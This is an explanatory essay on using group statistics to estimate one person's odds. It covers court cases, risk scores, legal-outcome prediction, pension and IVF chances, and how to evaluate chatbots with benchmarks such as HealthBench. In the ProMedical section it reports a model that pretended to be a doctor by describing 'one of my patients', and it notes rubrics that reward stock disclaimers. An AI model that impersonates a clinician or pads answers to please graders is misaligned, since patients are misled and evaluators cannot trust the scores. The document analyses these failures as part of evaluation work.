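Courts have also had to decide whether statistics about other people can count as evidence about one person. In December 1991, customs officers at New York's JFK airport stopped Charles Shonubi, who had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips. Federal guidelines based the sentence on the total quantity, but nobody knew how much he had carried on those trips, so Weinstein multiplied 427.4 grams by eight. The total of about 3.4 kilograms raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 151–188 months, and Weinstein sentenced Shonubi to 151 months.

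An appeals court rejected the multiplication and asked for "specific evidence", such as drug records or an admission. Weinstein then obtained the quantities officers had seized from 117 other Nigerian couriers at JFK over the same period. A government expert had a computer pick seven of those loads at random and add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. The expert concluded there was a 75% chance that Shonubi had carried more than 2.7 kilograms on the seven trips. Court-appointed experts instead assumed that couriers start small and learn to swallow more, which gave a total of about 1.5 or 1.9 kilograms for all eight trips. Weinstein settled on one to three kilograms and, after an increase for obstructing justice, imposed the same 151-month sentence.

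The 75% figure accounted only for random variation in which loads the simulation drew. All 117 couriers had been caught, and if officers catch people with heavy loads more often, those loads would overstate what Shonubi carried on the trips when he got through. The simulation also treated his seven trips as if seven different people had made them. A courier who habitually carries light or heavy loads would have a total further from the average.

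The appeals court rejected this estimate too. In *United States v. Shonubi*, Newman (1997) wrote that records of what 117 other people had done were not specific evidence of what Shonubi had done. Weinstein had pointed out that even the 427.4 grams was an estimate, because a chemist had weighed the heroin in only four of the 103 balloons. That estimate, however, came from Shonubi's own balloons. The defence's statistician added that the chemist had picked the four at random, whereas nobody had picked the eighth trip at random to represent the earlier seven. Newman thought this distinction applied especially to estimates based on the 117 couriers.

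### Choosing a class in court

Colyvan, Regan and Ferson (2001), in *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*, object that Shonubi belonged to many groups besides heroin couriers, such as toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, and that the estimate depended on which group the court chose. The legal scholar Peter Tillers replied in *Are You Burdened by Your Reference Classes?* (2004) that Weinstein had used the statistics to set a punishment, not to decide whether Shonubi was guilty. That corrects what the first paper's title suggests, but it doesn't settle which group to use.

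Lawyers have an incentive to choose comparison groups that help their clients. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her risk after exposure is 3%. If the court compares her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, whose risk is 1%, the spill tripled her risk. If it compares her with smokers, whose risk is 2%, the spill raised her risk by only half, and she loses.

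Cheng proposes choosing the group with a method from statistics. A group that is too broad leaves out useful information, like a straight line drawn through curved data, while in a group that is too narrow, chance can look like a pattern. Statisticians compare models using formulas that favour a close fit to the data and penalise complexity. Cheng admits that this method can't find the best possible group, but a court only has to decide which side's group is better.

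This is a sensible way to narrow the argument, but different formulas can give different answers. The man awaiting an operation could use the 8% complication rate for all 10,000 patients in the register or the 20% rate for his 25 closest matches. Giving those 25 their own rate improves the fit by 3.6 points on the scale these formulas use. The Akaike information criterion, which Cheng recommends in a longer essay, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), subtracts 2 points for the extra rate, so it favours using the 25. The Bayesian information criterion, another standard formula, subtracts 9.2 points with this many patients, so it favours using the whole register. With one fewer complication among the 25, the Akaike criterion would also favour the whole register.

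Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, suggests a simpler approach, in which the court finds out which features are correlated with the outcome and then counts the people who share all of them. Being a courier at JFK in 1991 plausibly affects how much heroin someone carries, but being a toll collector doesn't. Franklin concedes that if too few people share all the relevant features and the statistics for broader groups conflict, the problem "unfortunately is unsolved".

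Better statistics might not have changed the result for Shonubi. Newman wanted stronger proof partly because the guidelines punished uncharged conduct as severely as conduct that led to a conviction. Weinstein complained that the specific evidence rule denigrated modern principles of evidence. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, defends it as a political choice that protects personal autonomy, not a scientific finding. This defense makes sense when a court is deciding how long to imprison someone. The woman with the dismissal claim is only deciding what to do next, so she can reasonably use figures about other workers if she knows who they were.

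### The warning in State v. Loomis

Wisconsin's highest court was more willing to allow group statistics in sentencing. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to driving a stolen car and evading police in 2013. His trial judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that scores people's risk of reoffending. According to ProPublica, the judge said the program had identified Loomis as "an individual who is at high risk to the community" and gave him six years in prison.

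In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use risk scores. Judges can't use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that include a score must carry a written warning, including a caution that the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders but "not a particular high-risk individual".

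That caution corrects the trial judge's wording, but it has the same weakness as "results vary", because it is true of every risk score. Other parts of the warning are more useful. Judges must hear that nobody had yet tested COMPAS on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. But none of the required cautions gives the share of people with a given score who go on to reoffend. Without that figure, a judge has to guess how likely a person rated "high" risk is to reoffend.

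### Can a model predict the result?

Lera and colleagues tested how well software can forecast the outcome of an ongoing case. A language model extracted information from 835,190 filings and orders in 102,721 US civil cases, and a separate trained model estimated the chances of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. Each forecast used only documents already filed, and the team tested the forecasts on later cases.

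The model's forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with about 44% for always predicting a plaintiff loss. When the model put the chance of a win or a loss above 90%, it was right 95–97% of the time. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the most useful clue. Injury claims and other torts were the easiest to predict, and business, property and intellectual-property disputes were among the hardest. More information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts for predictable cases but added little for the others. Because some cases are inherently uncertain, a chatbot that keeps asking a user for details may never reach a confident answer.

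The team counted a case as settled only if the record identified a settlement, and counted dismissals as losses. A plaintiff who was paid in a private settlement and then dropped the case could therefore be counted as having lost. This may be one reason only 34% of these cases count as settled, about half the rate Klerman and Lee give.

Many other tests give the model facts from the final judgment, which a real litigant doesn't have. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem using 33,158 claims from UK employment tribunals. The models, which included DeepSeek, read a short description of each claim and a summary of the facts, both extracted from the judgment. The instructions for the summaries were meant to keep out the result, but reviewers found clues to it in 26% of the test claims, and models did better on those.

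The team then used DeepSeek to choose 200 three-word phrases that seemed to give away the result, such as "respondents failed to". A simple model given only these phrases predicted outcomes better than law PhD students who had the full summaries. Removing the phrases before training barely lowered the score, and Watson and colleagues conclude that the texts still contain useful information. They may be right, but other clues could have survived. A law professor who checked 30 of DeepSeek's decisions agreed with only 53%. A judge who has ruled against a worker may also select different facts, and removing phrases would leave those facts in the text.

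Watson and colleagues also cite a study of the European Court of Human Rights in which predictions got worse when models used documents written before the judgment. Those documents may have left out relevant facts as well as clues to the result, but a person asking a chatbot about a pending case also has only information from before the judgment. High scores on facts taken from judgments are therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot would predict her case.

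A model can also assume the wrong base rate. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports that this kind of mismatch ruined calibration when a language model's output was fed into a Bayesian calculation, and that adjusting a single parameter restored it. Suppose a model assumes that plaintiffs win half of all cases and gives one plaintiff a 60% chance. This means the facts of her case multiplied the odds by 1.5. If plaintiffs in cases like hers actually win 22% of the time, her chance on the same facts is about 30%.

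Watson and colleagues' data contain a rough starting figure for the woman who lost her job. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, though a language model assigned most of those labels. A chatbot could answer:

> In a research sample of about 33,000 claims from UK employment tribunal judgments, about 40 in 100 succeeded, 49 in 100 failed, and the rest ended in some other way. The sample covers every kind of claim, not just unfair dismissal, and the figures don't show how many workers accepted a settlement instead. I can't use them to estimate your chances reliably yet. What reason did your employer give, and what happened before they dismissed you? If they've made you an offer, how much is it? Whether to accept it also depends on what you could win and what a hearing would cost you. The deadline for making a claim can be short, so it's worth checking now.

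### What a loss warning tells one customer

Since 2018, European regulators have required firms that sell contracts for difference (CFDs) to display a base rate, the share of retail customers' accounts that lose money. A CFD lets someone bet on the price of a share, currency or other asset without owning it, usually with a position several times larger than their deposit. The figure covers twelve months and includes fees, but leaves out accounts that held no CFDs in that time.

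Suppose a provider warns that 75% of its accounts lose money. This is a better base rate than most people get, because it has a stated outcome, group and period. But it counts accounts, not trades, so it doesn't mean that each trade has a 25% chance of making money. It also counts a €5 loss the same as a €50,000 loss, so the same warning can go with different average results. If the losing accounts lose €2,000 on average and the others gain €1,000, the average customer loses €1,250. If the losing accounts lose €300 on average and the others gain €900, the average customer breaks even.

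A customer may reply that he is better than most traders because he made money last year. Suppose one trader in ten is skilled and has a 70% chance of a profitable year, while the rest have a 20% chance. Then 25% of all traders make money, which matches the warning. Among those who do, 28% are skilled, so their average chance of another profitable year is 34%. His good year should raise his estimate, but he would still be more likely to lose money than to make it.

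Comparing providers is also difficult. A firm that displays 68% may have more experienced customers than one that displays 80%, and he wouldn't gain their experience by switching to it. Similarly, one IVF clinic may treat patients with better chances than another clinic's patients.

It is hard to tell whether the warning changes what people do. Regulators introduced it together with limits on the size of positions and a ban on bonuses for trading, so a fall in trading or losses after 2018 could be due to any of these. A fair test would show the percentage to a random selection of new customers and compare their deposits and trading with those of new customers who didn't see it. The test of weight-loss ads suggests that such a figure can lower people's expectations, but not that it changes their behavior.

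### Will a pension pot double?

A 45-year-old woman has £200,000 in a pension invested in shares. She asks a chatbot how likely the pension is to reach £400,000 in today's money by age 65 if she pays in nothing more. There are no data yet on how pensions like hers will do over the next twenty years, so the chatbot has to assume how fast shares will grow.

The table shows how much depends on that assumption. Growth rates are after inflation and fees, and each year's growth is modeled as independent, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

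| Typical growth per year | Typical pot at 65 | Chance of reaching £400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | £297,000 | 33% |
| 3% | £361,000 | 44% |
| 4% | £438,000 | 55% |
| 5% | £531,000 | 66% |
| 6% | £641,000 | 76% |

Each extra percentage point of growth adds about 11 percentage points to her chance of passing her target. A pension calculator that assumes 4% growth and shows only the typical pot would make her seem certain to pass it, though she has a 45% chance of missing it.

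Past returns can't settle which row is right. With swings this large, even a century of data showing growth of 4% a year would be compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 7%, which would put her chance between 23% and 84%. A century also contains only five separate twenty-year periods. And a country with a long, unbroken record of share prices is one whose market survived, so using its record alone would probably make the estimate too high.

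The chatbot should run this calculation in code and show its assumptions:

> If your pension typically grows by 4% a year after inflation and fees, you have about a 55 in 100 chance of reaching £400,000 in today's money by 65 without paying in more. At 3% the chance is about 44 in 100, and at 5% it is about 66 in 100. These growth rates are assumptions, and past returns can't show which one is right. For a chance of about 80 in 100 at 4% growth, you would need roughly £320,000 in the pension today. You could also make up the difference by paying in more over time or retiring later. If you tell me how much you could add each month and what other income you expect, I can work out how much difference they would make.

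## Testing whether a model answers these questions well

Before a hospital offers patients a chatbot, it needs to know whether the chatbot answers questions about personal odds well. Staff can learn a lot in an afternoon by asking the same question many times, changing one detail at a time. Checking whether the percentages are accurate takes longer, because staff need to know the outcomes of hundreds of people.

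### Five variations on one question

The test works best with a question that has a published answer, such as:

> I'm 34, I live in England and I'm about to start IVF with my own eggs. What's the chance that one egg collection will lead to a baby?

The UK figures are about 41 in 100 for women under 38 and 19 in 100 for older women. The tester should ask the question 20 times, then each altered version 20 times. Each attempt needs a new chat with memory switched off, so that the model can't reuse an earlier answer or a detail the tester has removed.

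| Test | Change to the question | Good response | Bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | None | Close to 41 in 100 each time, for the same group and outcome | 35% in one chat and 60% in the next |
| Change a relevant detail | "I'm 41" | About 19 in 100 | A warning about age, but still 41 in 100 |
| Change an irrelevant detail | Add "I have two cats", then change it to "two dogs" | The same figure as before | A different figure, or a reason why pets matter |
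| Withhold a decisive detail | Leave out "I'm 34" | A question about her age, or a figure for each age group | One figure that doesn't mention age |
| Add a detail outside the data | "I'm 54" | An explanation that the data include hardly any women of 54 using their own eggs, and that her chance is far below 19 in 100 | 19 in 100 because she is over 37, or a precise guess such as 2.7% |

Some variation is harmless. If repeated answers have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the averages of two sets of 20 answers can easily differ by 2.5 points by chance. A one-point shift between cats and dogs could therefore easily be chance, but a six-point shift is probably a real fault. ChatGPT graded the Apple Watch owner's heart anywhere from F to B, which would clearly fail.

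The tester should record each number and what it measures. Answers of 38% and 41% can both be correct if one is per embryo transfer and the other per egg collection, but a model that switches between them without noting the change still fails.

Adding irrelevant details to a question tests whether a model ignores them. A mention of pets is an easy test, and past use of the contraceptive pill is a harder one because it sounds medically relevant but isn't an important predictor of success with IVF.

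### Scoring estimates against outcomes

A model could pass all five tests by looking up one official figure and still give poor estimates when no such figure exists. To check those estimates, a tester needs records of people whose outcomes are known, and should show the model only what doctors knew before the outcome.

Suppose 1,000 patients have an operation and 200 have a complication. Half the patients are in a low-risk group with a 10% complication rate, and half are in a high-risk group with a 30% rate. The table compares four invented programs. The first predicts a 20% risk, the base rate, for every patient.

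| Estimate for low-risk and high-risk patients | Average estimate | AUC | Squared error | Compared with the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.16 | – |
| 10% and 30% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.15 | 6% better |
| 0% and 40% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.16 | No better |
| 20% and 60% | 40% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 25% worse |

The last column comes from this formula:

Gain over the base rate = 1 − (model's squared error / squared error from giving everyone the base rate)

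The last three programs discriminate equally well, because each gives the high-risk patients a higher figure. Only the one that gives 10% and 30% is also calibrated for both groups. The program that gives 0% and 40% has the right average, but 50 of the 500 people given a 0% risk have a complication. The figures of 20% and 60% are twice the true risks, so patients would be better off hearing the base rate.

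A gain of 6% is the most that any program could achieve by separating patients into these two groups. In the Turkish IVF study, Gemini's gain was under 3%, while ChatGPT's estimates were about 24% worse than the base rate. For a fair comparison, the base rate should come from earlier patients.

A tester would need about 470 patients to have an 80% chance of showing that the 10% and 30% estimates beat the base rate. One patient's outcome shows very little. A patient who is told her risk is 20% and then has the complication may conclude that the chatbot was wrong, but one in five people given an accurate 20% will have the complication. If someone thought the true rate for patients like her was equally likely to be 20% or 40%, her complication should raise their confidence in the 40% only from 50% to 67%.

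If a chatbot correctly tells 100 people that their operations each carry a 20% risk of a complication, between 12 and 28 of them should nearly always have one, so 40 would be strong evidence that the estimates were too low. One person's outcome can refute only an estimate of 0% or 100%. But a tester can show that an answer was wrong without waiting for any outcome if the chatbot took its 20% from figures for a different operation.

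### What HealthBench measures

OpenAI's HealthBench is a set of realistic health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Two of its seven themes matter most for estimating one person's odds. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), "context seeking" tests whether a model notices that important details are missing and asks for them. "Responding under uncertainty" tests whether it expresses uncertainty when a case is ambiguous or the evidence is weak. Neither theme compares a model's percentages with what happened to patients.

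OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) gives these scores out of 100, adjusted for the length of the answers:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol, August version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 | 54.0 |

OpenAI doesn't break these scores down by theme, so they don't show how well either model asks for details or handles uncertainty. The newest test, HealthBench Professional, is less relevant to patients because its 525 cases are questions from clinicians (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Later scores also need some care, since OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench results nearly three weeks after publication to correct a misconfiguration (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

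Leading models from Moonshot, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all scored between 61% and 63% in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses 610 of the mental-health conversations. These scores are too close to rank the models.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) gives scores by theme for the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results: 35% on context seeking and 47% on responding under uncertainty. But these scores cover only accuracy and completeness, so a summary could do well without asking for anything. OpenAI reports in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek needed context than older models and than doctors who wrote their own answers, but doesn't say how large the difference was.

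Doctors disagree about when a model should ask for more information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which two or more doctors judged whether an answer met a criterion. The doctors disagreed in 30% of the context-seeking cases, compared with 19% of those about uncertainty. Missing or ambiguous information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A few points of a model's context-seeking score may therefore depend on which doctors marked the answers.

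HealthBench has a sensible rule for emergencies that depend on a missing fact. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) points out that under it a model can either ask for the fact or explain what to do in each case. The same rule suits the IVF question that gives no age, where giving figures for women under and over 38 is as useful as asking for the age.

### Whether rubrics reward stock warnings

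*WHBench* (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026) tested 22 models in March 2026 on 47 women's health questions, ten of them about fertility. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 72.1% overall and 71.4% on fertility. One question, about the birth rate per embryo transfer at age 38 compared with 32, is close to a request for personal odds.

Three of the fertility questions are labelled "missing information", which refers to facts that a poor answer leaves out. They don't test whether a model notices a gap in the question. The instructions prohibit clarifying questions and require every model to state how certain it is, so a high score doesn't show that a model would ask good clarifying questions or express its certainty well with an ordinary user.

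*WHBench* adds 4 points to an answer for appropriate uncertainty and subtracts 3 if it is missing. It adds 5 for referring the patient to care when appropriate and subtracts 4 for failing to. No criterion specifically covers saying which group a number comes from, although the experts' checklists for individual questions may reward it. The two AI judges agreed poorly when scoring uncertainty, with a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

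*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains a clearer example of the problem. A woman of 31 who has been trying to conceive for six years asks a model about her chances with IVF, and it estimates "25–35% per cycle". As printed, the answer omits which women the rate describes and whether a cycle means an egg collection or an embryo transfer. It loses no marks for either omission, but loses part of a mark for lacking a formal "Not Medical Advice" disclaimer.

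The marking also awards a bonus for a cumulative rate of 50–65% but doesn't specify the number of cycles. If every cycle had an independent 25–35% chance, the total would be 44–58% after two cycles and 58–73% after three. Geng and colleagues do reject the answer, with good reason, because the model pretended to be a doctor by describing "one of my patients".

Saying "not medical advice" doesn't help the woman judge whether 25–35% applies to her, though disclaimers can be useful. In another case, *ProMedical*'s medical experts corrected a rubric that had penalised a model for saying it was an AI, which users ought to know. Geng and colleagues also use such rubrics to train models, and a model that earns marks for disclaimers will probably write more of them. One sample marking can't show how often models earn marks this way.

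Rubrics can also encourage padding because an answer that says more has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI therefore takes 2.99 points off a HealthBench score for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This discourages long lists of caveats, but a short stock warning barely lowers the score.

Phrases that satisfy a grader may not affect readers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", lowered people's confidence in a model's answers and made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges did not significantly affect people's confidence in the model's answers.

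### Grading how doctors state a risk

A rubric for doctors comes closer to what a patient needs. In *Scoring Physician Risk Communication in Prostate Cancer Using Large Language Models* (Lopez-Garcia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), two annotators scored 487 sentences from transcripts of 20 visits by men with newly diagnosed prostate cancer. They used a scale from 0 to 5 for how precisely the doctor stated a risk and how well the doctor tailored it to the patient. The sentences covered the cancer itself, life expectancy and three side effects of treatment.

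The top grade has different requirements for each topic:

- **The cancer:** a numerical risk at the end of the patient's own life expectancy, with and without treatment.
- **Life expectancy:** a specific estimate based on factors such as his age and health.
- **Side effects:** a number for a stated period that refers to his individual characteristics.

Only 59 of the 487 sentences (12%) received a 5. GPT-4o's scores matched the annotators' final scores for 85–92% of the test sentences, depending on the topic. The annotators had agreed with each other on 83–87% before discussing their differences, so a language model can apply this rubric about as consistently as a person. The sample is small, though, and all the patients had the same disease.

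The order of the requirements matters because each grade builds on the one below. One doctor told a patient that his risk of dying of the cancer within 25 years was 15–20% without treatment and 5–10% with it, which scored 4. Another told a man that he would probably live 11 more years and had a 47% chance of dying of the cancer if he did nothing. That statement is more specific to the patient, but on its own it would score only 3 because it doesn't give the risk with treatment for comparison.

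The rubric also doesn't cover where a number comes from or whether it is right. A chatbot could get a 5 for inventing "a 12% risk of incontinence at one year for a healthy man of 62", while one that honestly reported "10% at one year among all men who have this operation" would get a 4.

### A short rubric for personal odds

The rubric below gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points. An answer fails if it scores 0 for either the group or the number. Disclaimers don't affect the score.

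| Item | What earns 2 points | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Question | States the outcome, the period and what the percentage counts | Evidence that people misread percentages without this, but judgment that stating it helps |
| Group | Says whose outcomes the number describes and gives the source, or admits that it is the model's own estimate | Judgment, because one person belongs to groups with different rates |
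| Number | Matches a suitable published rate or tested calculator, or gives an honest range or no number if neither exists | Evidence for using calculators, judgment about when to give no number |
| Personal details | Adjusts for relevant details without double counting, and ignores irrelevant ones | Arithmetic when the rates are known, otherwise judgment |
| Missing details | Asks for a detail that could change the decision, or gives a figure for each possibility | Evidence that users leave out important facts, judgment about when to ask |
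| Wording | Gives absolute chances in numbers | Evidence from experiments with patients and the public |
| Fit | Names the most important feature the figure leaves out and says whether it would raise or lower the number | Mostly judgment, with indirect evidence from tests of disclaimers in advertising |

The equal weights and the automatic fail are also judgments. A hospital can check whether the rubric works by taking a good answer and replacing the description of the group with "This is not medical advice", which should lower the score. Two people should also mark the same 50 answers separately. If they often disagree about a rubric item, its wording needs to be more specific.
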